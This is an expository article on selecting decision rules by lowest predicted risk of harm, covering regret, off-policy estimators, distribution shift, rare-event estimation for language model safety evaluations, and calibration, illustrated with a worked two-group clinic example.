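# Choosing decision rules by the lowest predicted risk of harm: calibration, data coverage and proxy optimisation

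## The decision problem and the language it needs

A *decision rule* maps what someone knows about a case to an action; much of the literature calls it a policy. Doctors, judges, lenders and fraud investigators all use such rules, many of which take a predicted probability as an input. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) cites an American breast cancer guideline, which recommends that doctors consider a preventive drug when a woman's predicted probability of invasive cancer within five years exceeds 0.0166. Raising that threshold to 0.03 would create a different rule, under which fewer women would take the drug and presumably more would develop cancer.

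A decision-maker choosing between such rules can train a model on records of past cases to predict how often harm would occur under each rule, and then adopt the rule with the lowest predicted rate. Explaining where this can go wrong requires a few terms.

The *candidate set* is the set of rules the decision-maker can choose from. The *harm event* is a yes-or-no outcome that the decision-maker defines in advance, such as death within 30 days. A careless definition can make the whole comparison misleading. Trials of warfarin, a blood thinner for people with an irregular heartbeat, have customarily counted stroke as the main outcome and major bleeding as a secondary one, although the bleeding is serious enough to prompt strong warnings to patients. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, argues that any judgement of the drug should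 consider both together. If the harm event covers only strokes, a rule that prevents strokes but causes bleeds will appear to have no downside.

The *true risk* of a rule is the probability of the harm event if the decision-maker followed that rule:

R(rule) = P(harm if the rule is followed).

When cases fall into groups, a rule's risk of harm is each group's share of the population multiplied by the probability of harm under the action the rule assigns to that group, summed over all groups. The "if" in the definition matters because, when doctors reserve a drug for their sickest patients, for example, the high frequency of harm among those who take it is a poor guide to what the drug would do to everyone else.

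Nobody observes the true risk. The *predicted risk* is the same sum with a learned model's estimates in place of the true probabilities. *Plug-in selection* means choosing the rule with the lowest predicted risk, as if the predictions were exact. *Regret* is the true risk of the chosen rule minus the true risk of the best rule in the candidate set.

### A clinic with two groups of patients

A hypothetical clinic has *logged data* on 1,000 past patients, recording each patient's group, the action taken and the outcome. Treatment was assigned at random, with probability one half in group A and one in twenty in group B, so treated and untreated patients within a group do not differ systematically. For each combination of group and action, the clinic's model uses the frequency of harm in the records as its predicted risk.

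| Group | Action | Patients | Harmed | Predicted probability of harm | True probability (unknown to the clinic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | treated | 400 | 32 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A | untreated | 400 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | treated | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| B | untreated | 190 | 38 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Three of the four predictions are exactly right, which is a favourable assumption for the clinic. Four rules are possible. Group A makes up 80% of patients and group B 20%, so the predicted risk of treating only group B is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, and its true risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.10. The risks of the other three rules are calculated in the same way.

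| Rule | Predicted risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Treat B only | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Treat A only | 0.104 | 0.104 |
| Treat all | 0.084 | 0.124 |

Plug-in selection picks "B only". The clinic expects harm in 6% of its patients, but harm occurs in 10%. If the clinic had treated nobody, harm would have occurred in 8%, so its regret is two percentage points.

The mistake comes entirely from ten patients. If the true probability of harm is 0.30, we would expect three of them to be harmed, but only one was. A group of ten would have one or no harmed patients by chance about 15% of the time.

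### Where the set-up comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the general theory in papers of 1939 and 1945 and a treatise of 1950. Its central object, as Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, sets it out, is the statistical decision function, a mapping from data to an action. The clinic has two mappings that are easy to run together. A decision rule takes a patient and returns a treatment, whereas plug-in selection takes a thousand records and returns a decision rule. Wald's theory judges the latter. It asks how a way of using data would perform on average over all the samples that might have come in, and it asks this for every state of the world that the decision-maker considers possible. (Wald's own word for this average performance was "risk", so the word in older papers often means something other than the probability of harm under one fixed rule.)

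Since the true state is unknown, choosing a procedure requires a criterion for combining performance across states. A Bayesian averages over the states with a prior distribution. The maximin criterion ranks procedures by their worst outcome alone. Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, selects the procedure whose largest regret over all the states is smallest. With two options, as Manski explains, regret averaged over samples is the probability of picking the worse option times the loss from doing so. Suppose the clinic's other three estimates are always exact, and only the ten treated patients in group B vary from sample to sample. The clinic then wrongly treats group B in about 15% of samples and loses two points each time, for an average regret of 0.3 points. If the options were nearly tied, with a true probability of 0.21 for treated patients in group B, the clinic would err more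 often, in about 35% of samples, but each error would lose only 0.2 points and the average regret would be 0.07.

The application to treatment rules is more recent. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, bounded the maximum regret of rules that give each type of person the treatment that worked best for that type in a randomised experiment. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018), in *Who Should Be Treated?*, selected the rule with the best estimated average outcome in the sample from a restricted class of candidates. This is plug-in selection with welfare in place of harm. They proved that when the probabilities of treatment in the data are known, the average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, and that no other method can improve on that rate uniformly.

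So plug-in selection has a respectable defence, but it depends on several conditions. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017), the longer working paper, lists them: treatment in the data must be unrelated to patients' prospects once one knows their recorded characteristics, outcomes must lie within fixed limits, every type of person must have had at least some minimum chance of each treatment, and the class of rules must not be too rich. Future patients must also resemble past ones. The theorem concerns the quality of the choice and doesn't establish whether the estimate for the chosen rule, the clinic's 6%, is close to the truth.

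Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, raise a different objection, that plug-in selection ignores how precise each estimate is. It can choose an option with an imprecise estimate over one that scores almost as well and is estimated much more precisely. The clinic faces this problem because its 8% for "treat none" rests on 590 untreated patients, while the apparent advantage of "B only" rests on ten treated ones.

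Regret also depends on the benchmark. Kitagawa and Tetenov measure it against the best rule in the class, and Dominitz and Manski against the ideal decision of someone who knew the true probabilities. The difference can be large. A clinic that considered only "A only" and "treat all", and chose "A only", would have zero regret by the definition above, but its patients' rate of harm would be 2.4 points higher than if nobody got the treatment.

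### Accurate predictions and good decisions

Dominitz and Manski show that plug-in decisions have no regret given a correctly specified model, the right thresholds and unlimited data. Without those conditions, a more accurate model may not lead to a better choice, because a choice between two actions depends only on which side of a threshold the true probability lies. For this reason, Manski objects to the habit of ranking clinical prediction models by mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities.

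The clinic example supports the objection. The clinic's model errs only on treated patients in group B, by 0.20, and these are 1% of the records, so its mean squared error over the logged patients is 0.0004. A rival model that predicted a risk of 0.20 for treated patients in group A, where the true risk is 0.08, and was otherwise correct would have a mean squared error of 0.00576, about fourteen times as large. Yet a clinic using the rival model would treat nobody, which is the best choice available. The rival leads to the better choice because its error only makes a bad option rank lower, while the smaller error in the clinic's model makes a bad option rank first.

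More data does not always help. If the model has the wrong form, for instance a straight line fitted to a curved relationship, its estimates converge on wrong values as the sample grows. Dominitz and Manski find that regret then commonly stays above zero however large the sample. They also find settings where a moderate sample does better than an unlimited one, because random error sometimes moves a wrong prediction to the correct side of the threshold.

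A model can also lead to harmful decisions by accurately predicting the wrong thing. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves the therapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds the therapy from the patients it would help. Checking the model's predictions against the old records would have found no error. The model predicted survival under the hospital's existing practice, but the decision required predictions of survival with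 and without the therapy for each kind of patient.

### Two meanings of coverage, two sources of shift

*Data coverage*, also called overlap, is how often the logged data contain the actions that a candidate rule would take, in the cases where it would take them. For "treat none", the clinic has plenty of such records in both groups. For "B only", it has 400 in group A and ten in group B. *Interval coverage* is how often a stated interval contains the true value over repeated samples. Either can be good when the other is poor. A standard exact 95% interval for one harmed patient in ten runs from about 0.3% to 44.5%. It contains the true 30%, and the method has the interval coverage it claims, but the interval is wide because the data coverage is poor. Conversely, a hospital with thousands of treated patients can compute a very narrow interval that misses the true value if its doctors chose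 those patients for reasons missing from the records.

A second misreading of interval coverage is to treat an interval that contains zero as evidence of no effect. Manski illustrates this with an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir against COVID-19. Within 28 days, 19 of the 99 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 25 of the 100 on standard care. The 95% interval for the difference in mortality ran from 17.3 percentage points lower with the drugs to 5.7 points higher. Because the interval contained zero, the trial's investigators reported observing no benefit. But zero has no special status among the values in such an interval, and a clinician could reasonably have read the result as weak evidence in favour of the drugs.

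*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases or outcomes a model learned from and those it is used on. A decision-maker causes some of this shift by adopting a new rule. Treated patients from group B make up 1% of the total in the clinic's records, but 20% under "B only". An error of 0.20 for these patients adds only 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 to the average error in the records, but 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 under the new rule, which is the entire gap between the predicted 6% and the actual 10%. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows more generally that a bias that is small on the historical data can become large on the mix of cases and actions that a new rule creates. The paper also explains that held-out records can't test a rule the way they test predictions, because each record holds the outcome of the action someone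 took and not of a different action the new rule would have taken.

Adopting a rule can also change the frequencies that people later use to judge the model. In the radiotherapy example, survival worsens among patients with fast-growing tumours, so the model separates long from short survivors even better than before, and a hospital that monitored only this would see an improvement. A beneficial rule can also make the model look worse. Suppose a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving an effective drug to the patients at highest predicted risk. Fewer of them come to harm, so the model becomes worse at telling high from low risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove for their setting, which has a single yes-or-no patient feature, that if a model of this type is well calibrated both before and after its introduction (its probabilities match the observed frequencies both times), it has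 not changed outcomes and was therefore useless for the decision.

Other shifts would happen whether or not the clinic adopted the rule, as when a new strain of a disease spreads or the clinic starts to draw older patients. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) states that statistical prediction works only while past counts are reasonable predictions of the future, and that in practice statistical rules lose accuracy quickly. Before adopting a rule, the clinic can work out from its own records which patients will get a different treatment, but it has no similar list of the changes that will happen regardless of the rule.

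### Harm events and people made worse off

A rule's true risk counts all harm events, whatever their cause, and not only those in people whom the rule leaves worse off than they would otherwise have been. For example, some patients come to harm with or without treatment. Treatment leaves worse off only those who come to harm with it and would have been fine without it.

Suppose 70% of patients have a good outcome untreated and 80% have one when treated. This ten-point improvement might mean that treatment rescued 10% of patients and harmed nobody, or that it rescued 30% and harmed 20%. A trial of any size would give the same two percentages in either case, because no patient is observed both with and without treatment.

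The limits follow from counting. Write m₀ for the share with a good outcome untreated and m₁ for the share with a good outcome treated. Whoever is worse off for treatment belongs both to the share m₀ and to the share 1 − m₁ with a bad outcome when treated, so their number cannot exceed the smaller of the two. In the other direction, if m₀ is larger than m₁, at least the difference must have lost a good outcome. Hence

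max(0, m₀ − m₁) ≤ share made worse off ≤ min(m₀, 1 − m₁),

which for 70% and 80% gives a range from 0% to 20%. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that data on actual outcomes can never pin the share down further, except in degenerate cases where the outcome of one option is certain, unless one knows more about the individuals.

Information about groups can narrow the range when the limits are computed within each group and then averaged. Suppose the population is half men and half women, and good outcomes fall from 90% to 70% among the men and rise from 50% to 90% among the women. The overall figures are still 70% and 80%, but at least 20% of the men must be worse off, so the lower limit on the share of the population made worse off rises from 0% to 10%.

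In the clinic, switching from "treat none" to "B only" affects only group B, where good outcomes fall from 80% to 70%. Between 10% and 30% of that group, or 2% to 6% of all patients, are worse off. The net increase in harm events is two percentage points, the bottom of that range.

Choosing which of the two quantities should govern the decision is as much an ethical question as a statistical one. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. Anyone who maximises the average will treat the whole group. A doctor who takes "do no harm" literally may refuse, so Jin and Egami look for rules that keep the probability of making an individual worse off below a stated level. They call this probability the "harm rate", an unfortunate name because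 it could as easily mean the frequency of harm events. A low true risk does not imply that few people are made worse off, but the true risk has the advantage that it can be determined from data under the right conditions.

The clinic could have caught its mistake about group B at several points, and these determine the order of work. It first estimates each rule's risk from the logged data. It then compares the predicted probabilities with observed frequencies and checks which rules it can evaluate from its records. When choosing a rule, it has to allow for two problems: the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be too low, and its harm event may be only a proxy for the harm that matters. It then tests the chosen rule on new data, and someone has to keep monitoring the rule once it is in use.

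## Estimating the probability of harm under each rule

Held-out records can't test a decision rule the way they test predictions, because they lack some of the outcomes needed. "B only" would have prescribed a different treatment for 590 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, and the records don't show how those patients would have done on it.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares two established methods for handling the missing outcomes, and a combination of both. Its formulas are for rewards, such as clicks on advertisements, but they also apply to harm. For each patient i among n records, let yᵢ be 1 if the patient came to harm and 0 otherwise, and let sᵢ be 1 if the patient received the action that the candidate rule would have prescribed and 0 otherwise.

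### Predicting the missing outcomes

An outcome model predicts the probability of harm for any kind of patient under any action. Write mᵢ for its prediction for patient i under the candidate rule's action. The estimated risk is the average of these predictions:

outcome-model estimate = (1/n) Σ mᵢ.

This is how the clinic arrived at 6% for "B only".

The estimate's accuracy depends on the predictions for the actions the rule would take, but analysts fit the model without regard to the rule, as Dudík and colleagues point out. Bastani and colleagues describe a further problem with flexible machine-learning models. Analysts constrain these models to keep them from fitting noise (regularisation), and where data are scarce the constraint pulls predictions towards a default value. If the clinic's model had pulled its prediction for treated patients in group B towards the 8% for treated patients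 in group A, "B only" would have looked even safer.

### Reweighting the observed outcomes

Inverse probability weighting needs no predictions. It counts only the patients who happened to get the action the rule would have prescribed, and gives each a weight to make up for those who didn't. The weights depend on the *historical rule*, the rule by which the clinic assigned treatment in its records. Let pᵢ be the probability that the historical rule gave patient i the action that the candidate rule prescribes. Then

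weighting estimate = (1/n) Σ sᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ.

For "B only", each untreated patient in group A counts twice, because patients in that group had a 0.5 probability of going untreated. Each treated patient in group B counts twenty times, because the probability of treatment in that group was 0.05. Twenty untreated patients in group A and one treated patient in group B came to harm, so the estimate is 20/0.5 + 1/0.05 = 60 harms per 1,000 patients, or 6% again.

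Averaged over samples, the weighted count of harms equals the number expected under the rule. A patient whose probability of harm under the rule's action is r enters the count with probability pᵢ and adds 1/pᵢ if harmed, so the patient's expected contribution is pᵢ × r × 1/pᵢ = r.

However, any single estimate can be far off. If one more of the ten treated patients in group B had come to harm, the weighting estimate for "B only" would have risen from 6% to 8%, the same as for "treat none". Over repeated samples of this size, the estimate for "B only" would average the true 10%, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. Group B would account for 94% of the variance.

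A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. If the clinic had happened to treat twelve patients in group B instead of ten, their weights would have added up to 240, more than the 200 patients in the group. Dividing by the total weight partly corrects for this. Wan, Li and Wu (2026) note in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* that the variant introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow, but usually lowers the variance.

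### Combining the two

The doubly robust estimate starts from the outcome model's prediction for every patient. For those who got the rule's action, it then adds the model's error, weighted as before:

doubly robust estimate = (1/n) Σ [ mᵢ + sᵢ (yᵢ − mᵢ) / pᵢ ].

To see what this achieves, take one kind of patient. The true probability of harm under the rule's action is r, and the model predicts m. The historical rule took that action with probability p, but the analyst believes the probability was q. The average contribution of such a patient is

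m + (p/q)(r − m) = r + (m − r)(1 − p/q).

The bias is therefore the product of the outcome model's error, m − r, and the relative error in the treatment probability, 1 − p/q. In a randomised trial the analyst knows p and can set q = p, so the bias is zero however bad the outcome model is. The bias is also zero if the outcome model is exactly right (m = r), even when q is wrong.

When the outcome model and the estimated treatment probabilities are both wrong, the error in the doubly robust estimate depends on how wrong each is. Suppose an analyst's outcome model predicts a 0.10 risk of harm for treated patients in group B, when the true risk is 0.30. The analyst also estimates that the clinic treated each patient in the group with probability 0.04, when the true probability was 0.05. Averaged over samples, the outcome-model estimate for "B only" is then 4 percentage points too low, the weighting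 estimate is 1.5 points too high and the doubly robust estimate is 1 point too high.

The derivation requires the analyst to fix both the rule and the outcome model before using the records for the estimate, for instance by fitting the model on a separate part of the data. The clinic instead fitted its model to the same ten treated patients, so predicted and observed harm among them match exactly, the correction is zero, and the doubly robust estimate is again 6%.

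A model from another hospital would not have changed the estimate. If it had predicted 0.25 for treated patients in group B, the formula would have started from 50 harms in that group and then subtracted 30, leaving the same 20. All three methods give 6%, but this does not confirm the estimate, because each relies on the same ten patients for its information about treating group B. An unbiased method is right on average over many samples, but the clinic has only one, in which few of those ten patients happened to come to harm.

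A good outcome model reduces the variance, but even a perfect one would lower the standard deviation for "B only" only from 3.5 points to 3.0. Most of the variance comes from chance in whether a few heavily weighted patients come to harm, and no model can remove that.

Dudík and colleagues tested the estimators on nine public classification data sets. They knew every outcome, hid all but one randomly chosen outcome per case, and repeated this 500 times. The bias of the outcome model ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points, while the bias of weighting and the doubly robust method never exceeded 0.7 points. The typical error of the doubly robust estimate was no larger than that of weighting on eight of the nine data sets. On the two smallest, with 214 and 336 cases, even the outcome model had a smaller typical error than weighting, because with so few cases the variance of weighting added more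 error than the bias of the model.

### What all three methods assume

All three estimators require that no unrecorded factor influence both the action and the outcome. The clinic ensured this by assigning treatment at random within each group, but most records come from doctors who chose treatments for reasons that may not appear in the data. Suppose that half of group B is frail in a way the records omit, and that treatment harms 50% of frail patients and 10% of the others, for the true average of 30%. If doctors had treated nine non-frail patients for every frail one, harm among the treated would be 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 14%. All three estimators would then converge on 14% instead of 30% as the clinic collected more records. Even the doubly robust method would fail, because neither its outcome model nor its treatment probabilities can account for frailty.

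The historical rule must also have had a positive chance of taking every action the candidate rule would take. If the clinic had never treated anyone in group B, the weighting formula would have counted no harm in that group and returned 4% for "B only", the lowest estimate of any rule. Wan and colleagues note that no unbiased estimate from the logged data exists when such gaps affect a non-negligible share of cases. An outcome model would also produce an estimate, by extrapolating from other patients.

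Finally, one person's outcome must not depend on what other people receive. Guo, Jordan and Zhou (2022) give the example of job training in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response*. A trained jobseeker may fill a vacancy that someone else would have filled, so a programme that helps each trainee may do little for employment overall. If the harm event is unemployment, records from a small programme could make a rule that trains everybody look far safer than it is.

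### Sequences of decisions

Many rules apply repeatedly, as when a doctor adjusts a dose every day, and harm can follow at any step. The weight for a whole sequence is then the product of the weights for its steps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes this method for conversations with several turns. The weights soon become unmanageably large as steps are added. If the historical rule took the candidate's action half the time at each of ten steps, only about one record in 1,024 would match at every step, and it would carry a weight of 1,024.

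The usual alternative is to train a model of how each action changes the patient's state, apply the rule to simulated patients, and count how many runs end in harm. If the probability of harm is h at every step, the risk over T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Over 100 steps, a probability of 0.001 per step gives a risk of 9.5%, and 0.002 gives 18.1%. A model that predicts 0.001 when the true probability is 0.002 therefore underestimates the risk by almost nine percentage points. A thousand logged steps would contain one harm on average at the lower rate and two at the higher, far too few to tell the two rates apart.

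Errors about the patient's state can also add up, because each simulated step starts where the last one ended. Suppose the model underestimates blood pressure by 0.5 units at each step. If these errors persist, the simulated value is 10 units too low after 20 steps. If the patient's condition amplifies any discrepancy by 10% per step, the value is about 29 units too low. If the patient's body instead halves each discrepancy before the next step, the total error never reaches one unit. The reliability of a simulation therefore depends on the process it imitates as well as on its accuracy at a single step.

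Suppose that, at every step and in every state, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true probability. Then the predicted risk over T steps is within Tε of the true risk. For ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that allows an error of up to ten percentage points. This condition is hard to meet because it covers every state the new rule might lead to, including those that rarely or never occurred under the historical rule.

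High agreement between simulation and reality can also be misleading. *SimVerity* (2026), which compares verdicts from simulated and physical tests, defines the "false clearance risk" as the probability that a run fails in reality given that it passed in simulation. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 runs would fail in reality, and that the simulator flags five of them and passes the other 995 runs. It agrees with reality in 98.5% of runs, but the false clearance risk is 15/995, or 1.5%, only slightly lower than the 2% risk without a simulator.

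When real histories exist, an analyst can start from them and simulate only what comes next. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) does this for language models by having a new model continue conversations that users held with an earlier one. It then compares the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. The method beat estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content. Averaged over 20 categories, though, it scored no better than assuming the previous rate would continue. One source of error is that the earlier model's replies shaped the first part of each conversation, which the new model might have taken in a different direction.

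### Harms too rare to count

Suppose a hospital has followed a rule in n independent cases and nobody has come to harm. If the true risk were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper 95% bound,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A thousand harmless cases are therefore compatible with a risk of up to 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 harmed patients if a health service then applied the rule to a million people. Bringing the bound down to one in a million takes three million harmless cases.

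Only cases in which someone took the rule's action count towards n. If none of the ten treated patients in group B had come to harm, the upper bound for such patients would have been 26%, whatever the other 990 records contained. (With so few cases the approximation is rough: 3/n gives 30%.)

Language models make this problem urgent because developers test them on thousands of queries and then release them to users who send billions. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its standard deterministic procedure, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

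*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes direct sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. An analyst who can generate cases at will has better options. For example, Angell and colleagues sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. On their benchmarks, this method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

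Another option is to break a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of prompts lead to a moderately severe response, a tenth of those to a worse one, and so on, four such steps give a probability of one in 10,000. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues use this method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. They generate the prompts artificially and warn against reading the results as rates to expect in actual use.

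### Extrapolating from the highest scores

When even these methods cannot reach the scale of actual use, an analyst can extrapolate from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) replaces the yes-or-no record of harm with the probability p that a given query produces a harmful answer. Even a query that has never produced one has such a probability, and the highest values in a small test help predict the even higher values that would appear among a larger number of queries.

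Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then assume that among the highest scores

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test, and extend it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the maximum of many draws tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three types of distribution. The straight line belongs to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues give a heuristic argument for expecting that type here, but no proof.

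For example, suppose the worst 1% of queries have a probability of at least 0.001 and the worst 0.1% have at least 0.01. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 divides the logarithm by 1.5. If the straight line continues, each further tenfold step also divides it by 1.5. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.05, and the worst in 100,000 about 0.13.

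In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, Jones and colleagues forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four models made by Anthropic. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

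These figures mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other wording. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. The researchers correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

The method assumes that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. This assumption fails when attackers adapt their queries to the model or users find new applications. The test must also be large enough to reach the part of the tail where the line is straight, which is hard to judge from ten points. The experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, but the increase from a typical test to daily use can be a millionfold.

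Angell and colleagues later estimated the probability of any harmful answer directly, rather than the probability of a specific sentence. They used estimates for 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to reliably predict how dangerous the worst of the remaining 70% would be. But they split the requests at random, so the two parts were bound to be alike. An innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, which suggests that forecasts could be much less accurate if users phrased requests differently from the testers.

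In other fields, this kind of extrapolation requires a continuous measurement of something that leads up to the harm. For example, a hospital might be able to extrapolate from the concentration of a toxic drug in each patient's blood, but not from records that show only whether patients died.

### Which estimator suits which data

For single decisions with known treatment probabilities, the doubly robust estimate is the natural first choice, because a good outcome model makes it more precise and a bad one doesn't bias it. The case for it is stronger when the analyst has to estimate the probabilities. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, compared six estimators on rules that treat a fixed share of cases. With exact probabilities, weighting failed in 6.3% of test settings. When Li used estimated probabilities instead, it failed in between 37%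 and 63%, while the doubly robust estimate hardly changed. Li simulated the logged actions and kept every probability at 2% or higher, so the estimators may fail more often on real records.

Reporting several estimates side by side is useful, though the results are often sobering. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates for an algorithm that assigns refugees to American towns and cities. Researchers dispute whether outcome models exaggerate the algorithm's benefit. In one data set, where 34% of refugees had found work, the outcome model predicted an employment gain of 13 percentage points. Weighting gave 14 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 29, and the doubly robust method gave 10, with an interval from −4.5 to 24. The outcome-model estimate had no interval, so a reader who saw only that number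 would not have known how uncertain the gain was.

| Available data | Suitable method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Single decisions, known treatment probabilities | Doubly robust, with the outcome model fitted on separate records | A few heavily weighted cases determine the result |
| The same, but no usable outcome model | Weighting, preferably divided by the total weight | Higher variance |
| Unknown probabilities, but records of everything that influenced the decisions | Doubly robust, with estimated probabilities | Errors in both models, or a factor missing from the records |
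| No cases in which anyone took the rule's action | Outcome model, as an extrapolation | Nothing in the records can correct it |
| Long sequences of decisions | Simulation with a learned model | Small errors add up over the steps |
| Many cases under the rule and no harm | Upper bound of 3/n | The bound may be too high to be useful |
| Rare harm, but a continuous score for each case | Extrapolation from the highest scores | Future cases differ from those in the test |

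## Checking whether the predicted probabilities are calibrated

Nobody can check a predicted probability of harm against a single outcome. A patient with a prediction of 20% either comes to harm or doesn't. But the clinic can check whether harm befalls about 20% of all the patients with that prediction. A model is *calibrated* if this holds for every value v that it predicts:

P(harm | predicted probability = v) = v.

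### Measuring the error

The usual check is a reliability diagram. The analyst sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and plots the frequency of harm in each bin against the average prediction there. For a calibrated model, the points lie close to the diagonal. The *expected calibration error* reduces the diagram to one number:

Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |frequency of harm in the bin − average prediction in the bin|.

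The *maximum calibration error* is the largest of these gaps.

Binning can hide large errors. Suppose half the patients in the bin from 0.10 to 0.30 have a prediction of 0.12 and a true probability of 0.28, and the other half have a prediction of 0.28 and a true probability of 0.12. The average prediction and the expected frequency of harm are both 0.20, so the point lies on the diagonal. Yet every prediction is off by 0.16, and a doctor who treated only patients with predictions above 0.20 would treat the half at lower risk.

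Narrower bins would expose this error, but they would also show errors in correct predictions. If each case has its own bin, the frequency of harm in each bin is either 0 or 1, so a correct prediction of 0.20 shows an average gap of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, prove that this problem has no general solution. Without assumptions about the data, no procedure can guarantee a low expected calibration error unless its predictions mostly take a limited number of distinct values.

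The measure is also very sensitive to small changes in the predictions. In an example from the same paper, 75% of cases end in harm and the model predicts 0.75 for all of them, so its error is zero. If the model instead predicts 0.749 for the cases that will end in harm and 0.751 for the others, the error rises to 0.376. This small change matters to someone who acts on predictions of at least 0.75, because they would now act in all the cases that don't end in harm and none of those that do. Rossellini and colleagues use the example to argue against an alternative measure, the distance to the nearest calibrated model, which would be at most 0.001 here.

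### What calibration guarantees

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the benefits of calibration as "no surprises" and "no regrets". Suppose that harm causes a loss of 1, and that prevention always works and causes a loss of 0.15 per case. A decision-maker orders prevention whenever the predicted probability of harm exceeds 0.15, so each of those cases has a loss of 0.15. Among the other cases, if the predictions are calibrated, a share v of those with a prediction of v end in harm, so their average loss is v. The average loss across all cases is therefore the one that the predictions imply.

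Prevention lowers the total loss exactly when v exceeds 0.15, so no other way of responding to the same predictions would result in a lower loss. This guarantee is weaker than no regret in the sense defined earlier, because it doesn't cover rules that use other information about the case.

Such information can substantially improve decisions. Suppose the population consists of two equal groups with harm probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, and the model predicts 0.2 for everyone. The model is calibrated, but anyone relying on it will order prevention for everyone, at a cost of 0.15 per case. Someone who knew which group each person belonged to would order it only for the high-risk group, reducing the average cost to 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125.

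| Who gets prevention | Cost implied by the forecast | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nobody | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High-risk group only | 0.175 | 0.125 |
| Low-risk group only | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The forecast correctly predicts the harm from rules that treat everyone alike, but it ranks the best and worst rules equally. Calibration over the whole population is therefore not enough for comparing rules that treat groups differently.

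### Measures tied to the cost of decisions

In 2024, Hu and Wu proposed the *calibration decision loss*, which measures the harm from relying on miscalibrated predictions more directly than the expected calibration error does. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains that it is the most payoff a decision-maker can lose by trusting the predictions, across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. This loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error, so an expected calibration error of 0.05 could mean a loss of anything from 0.0025 to 0.10.

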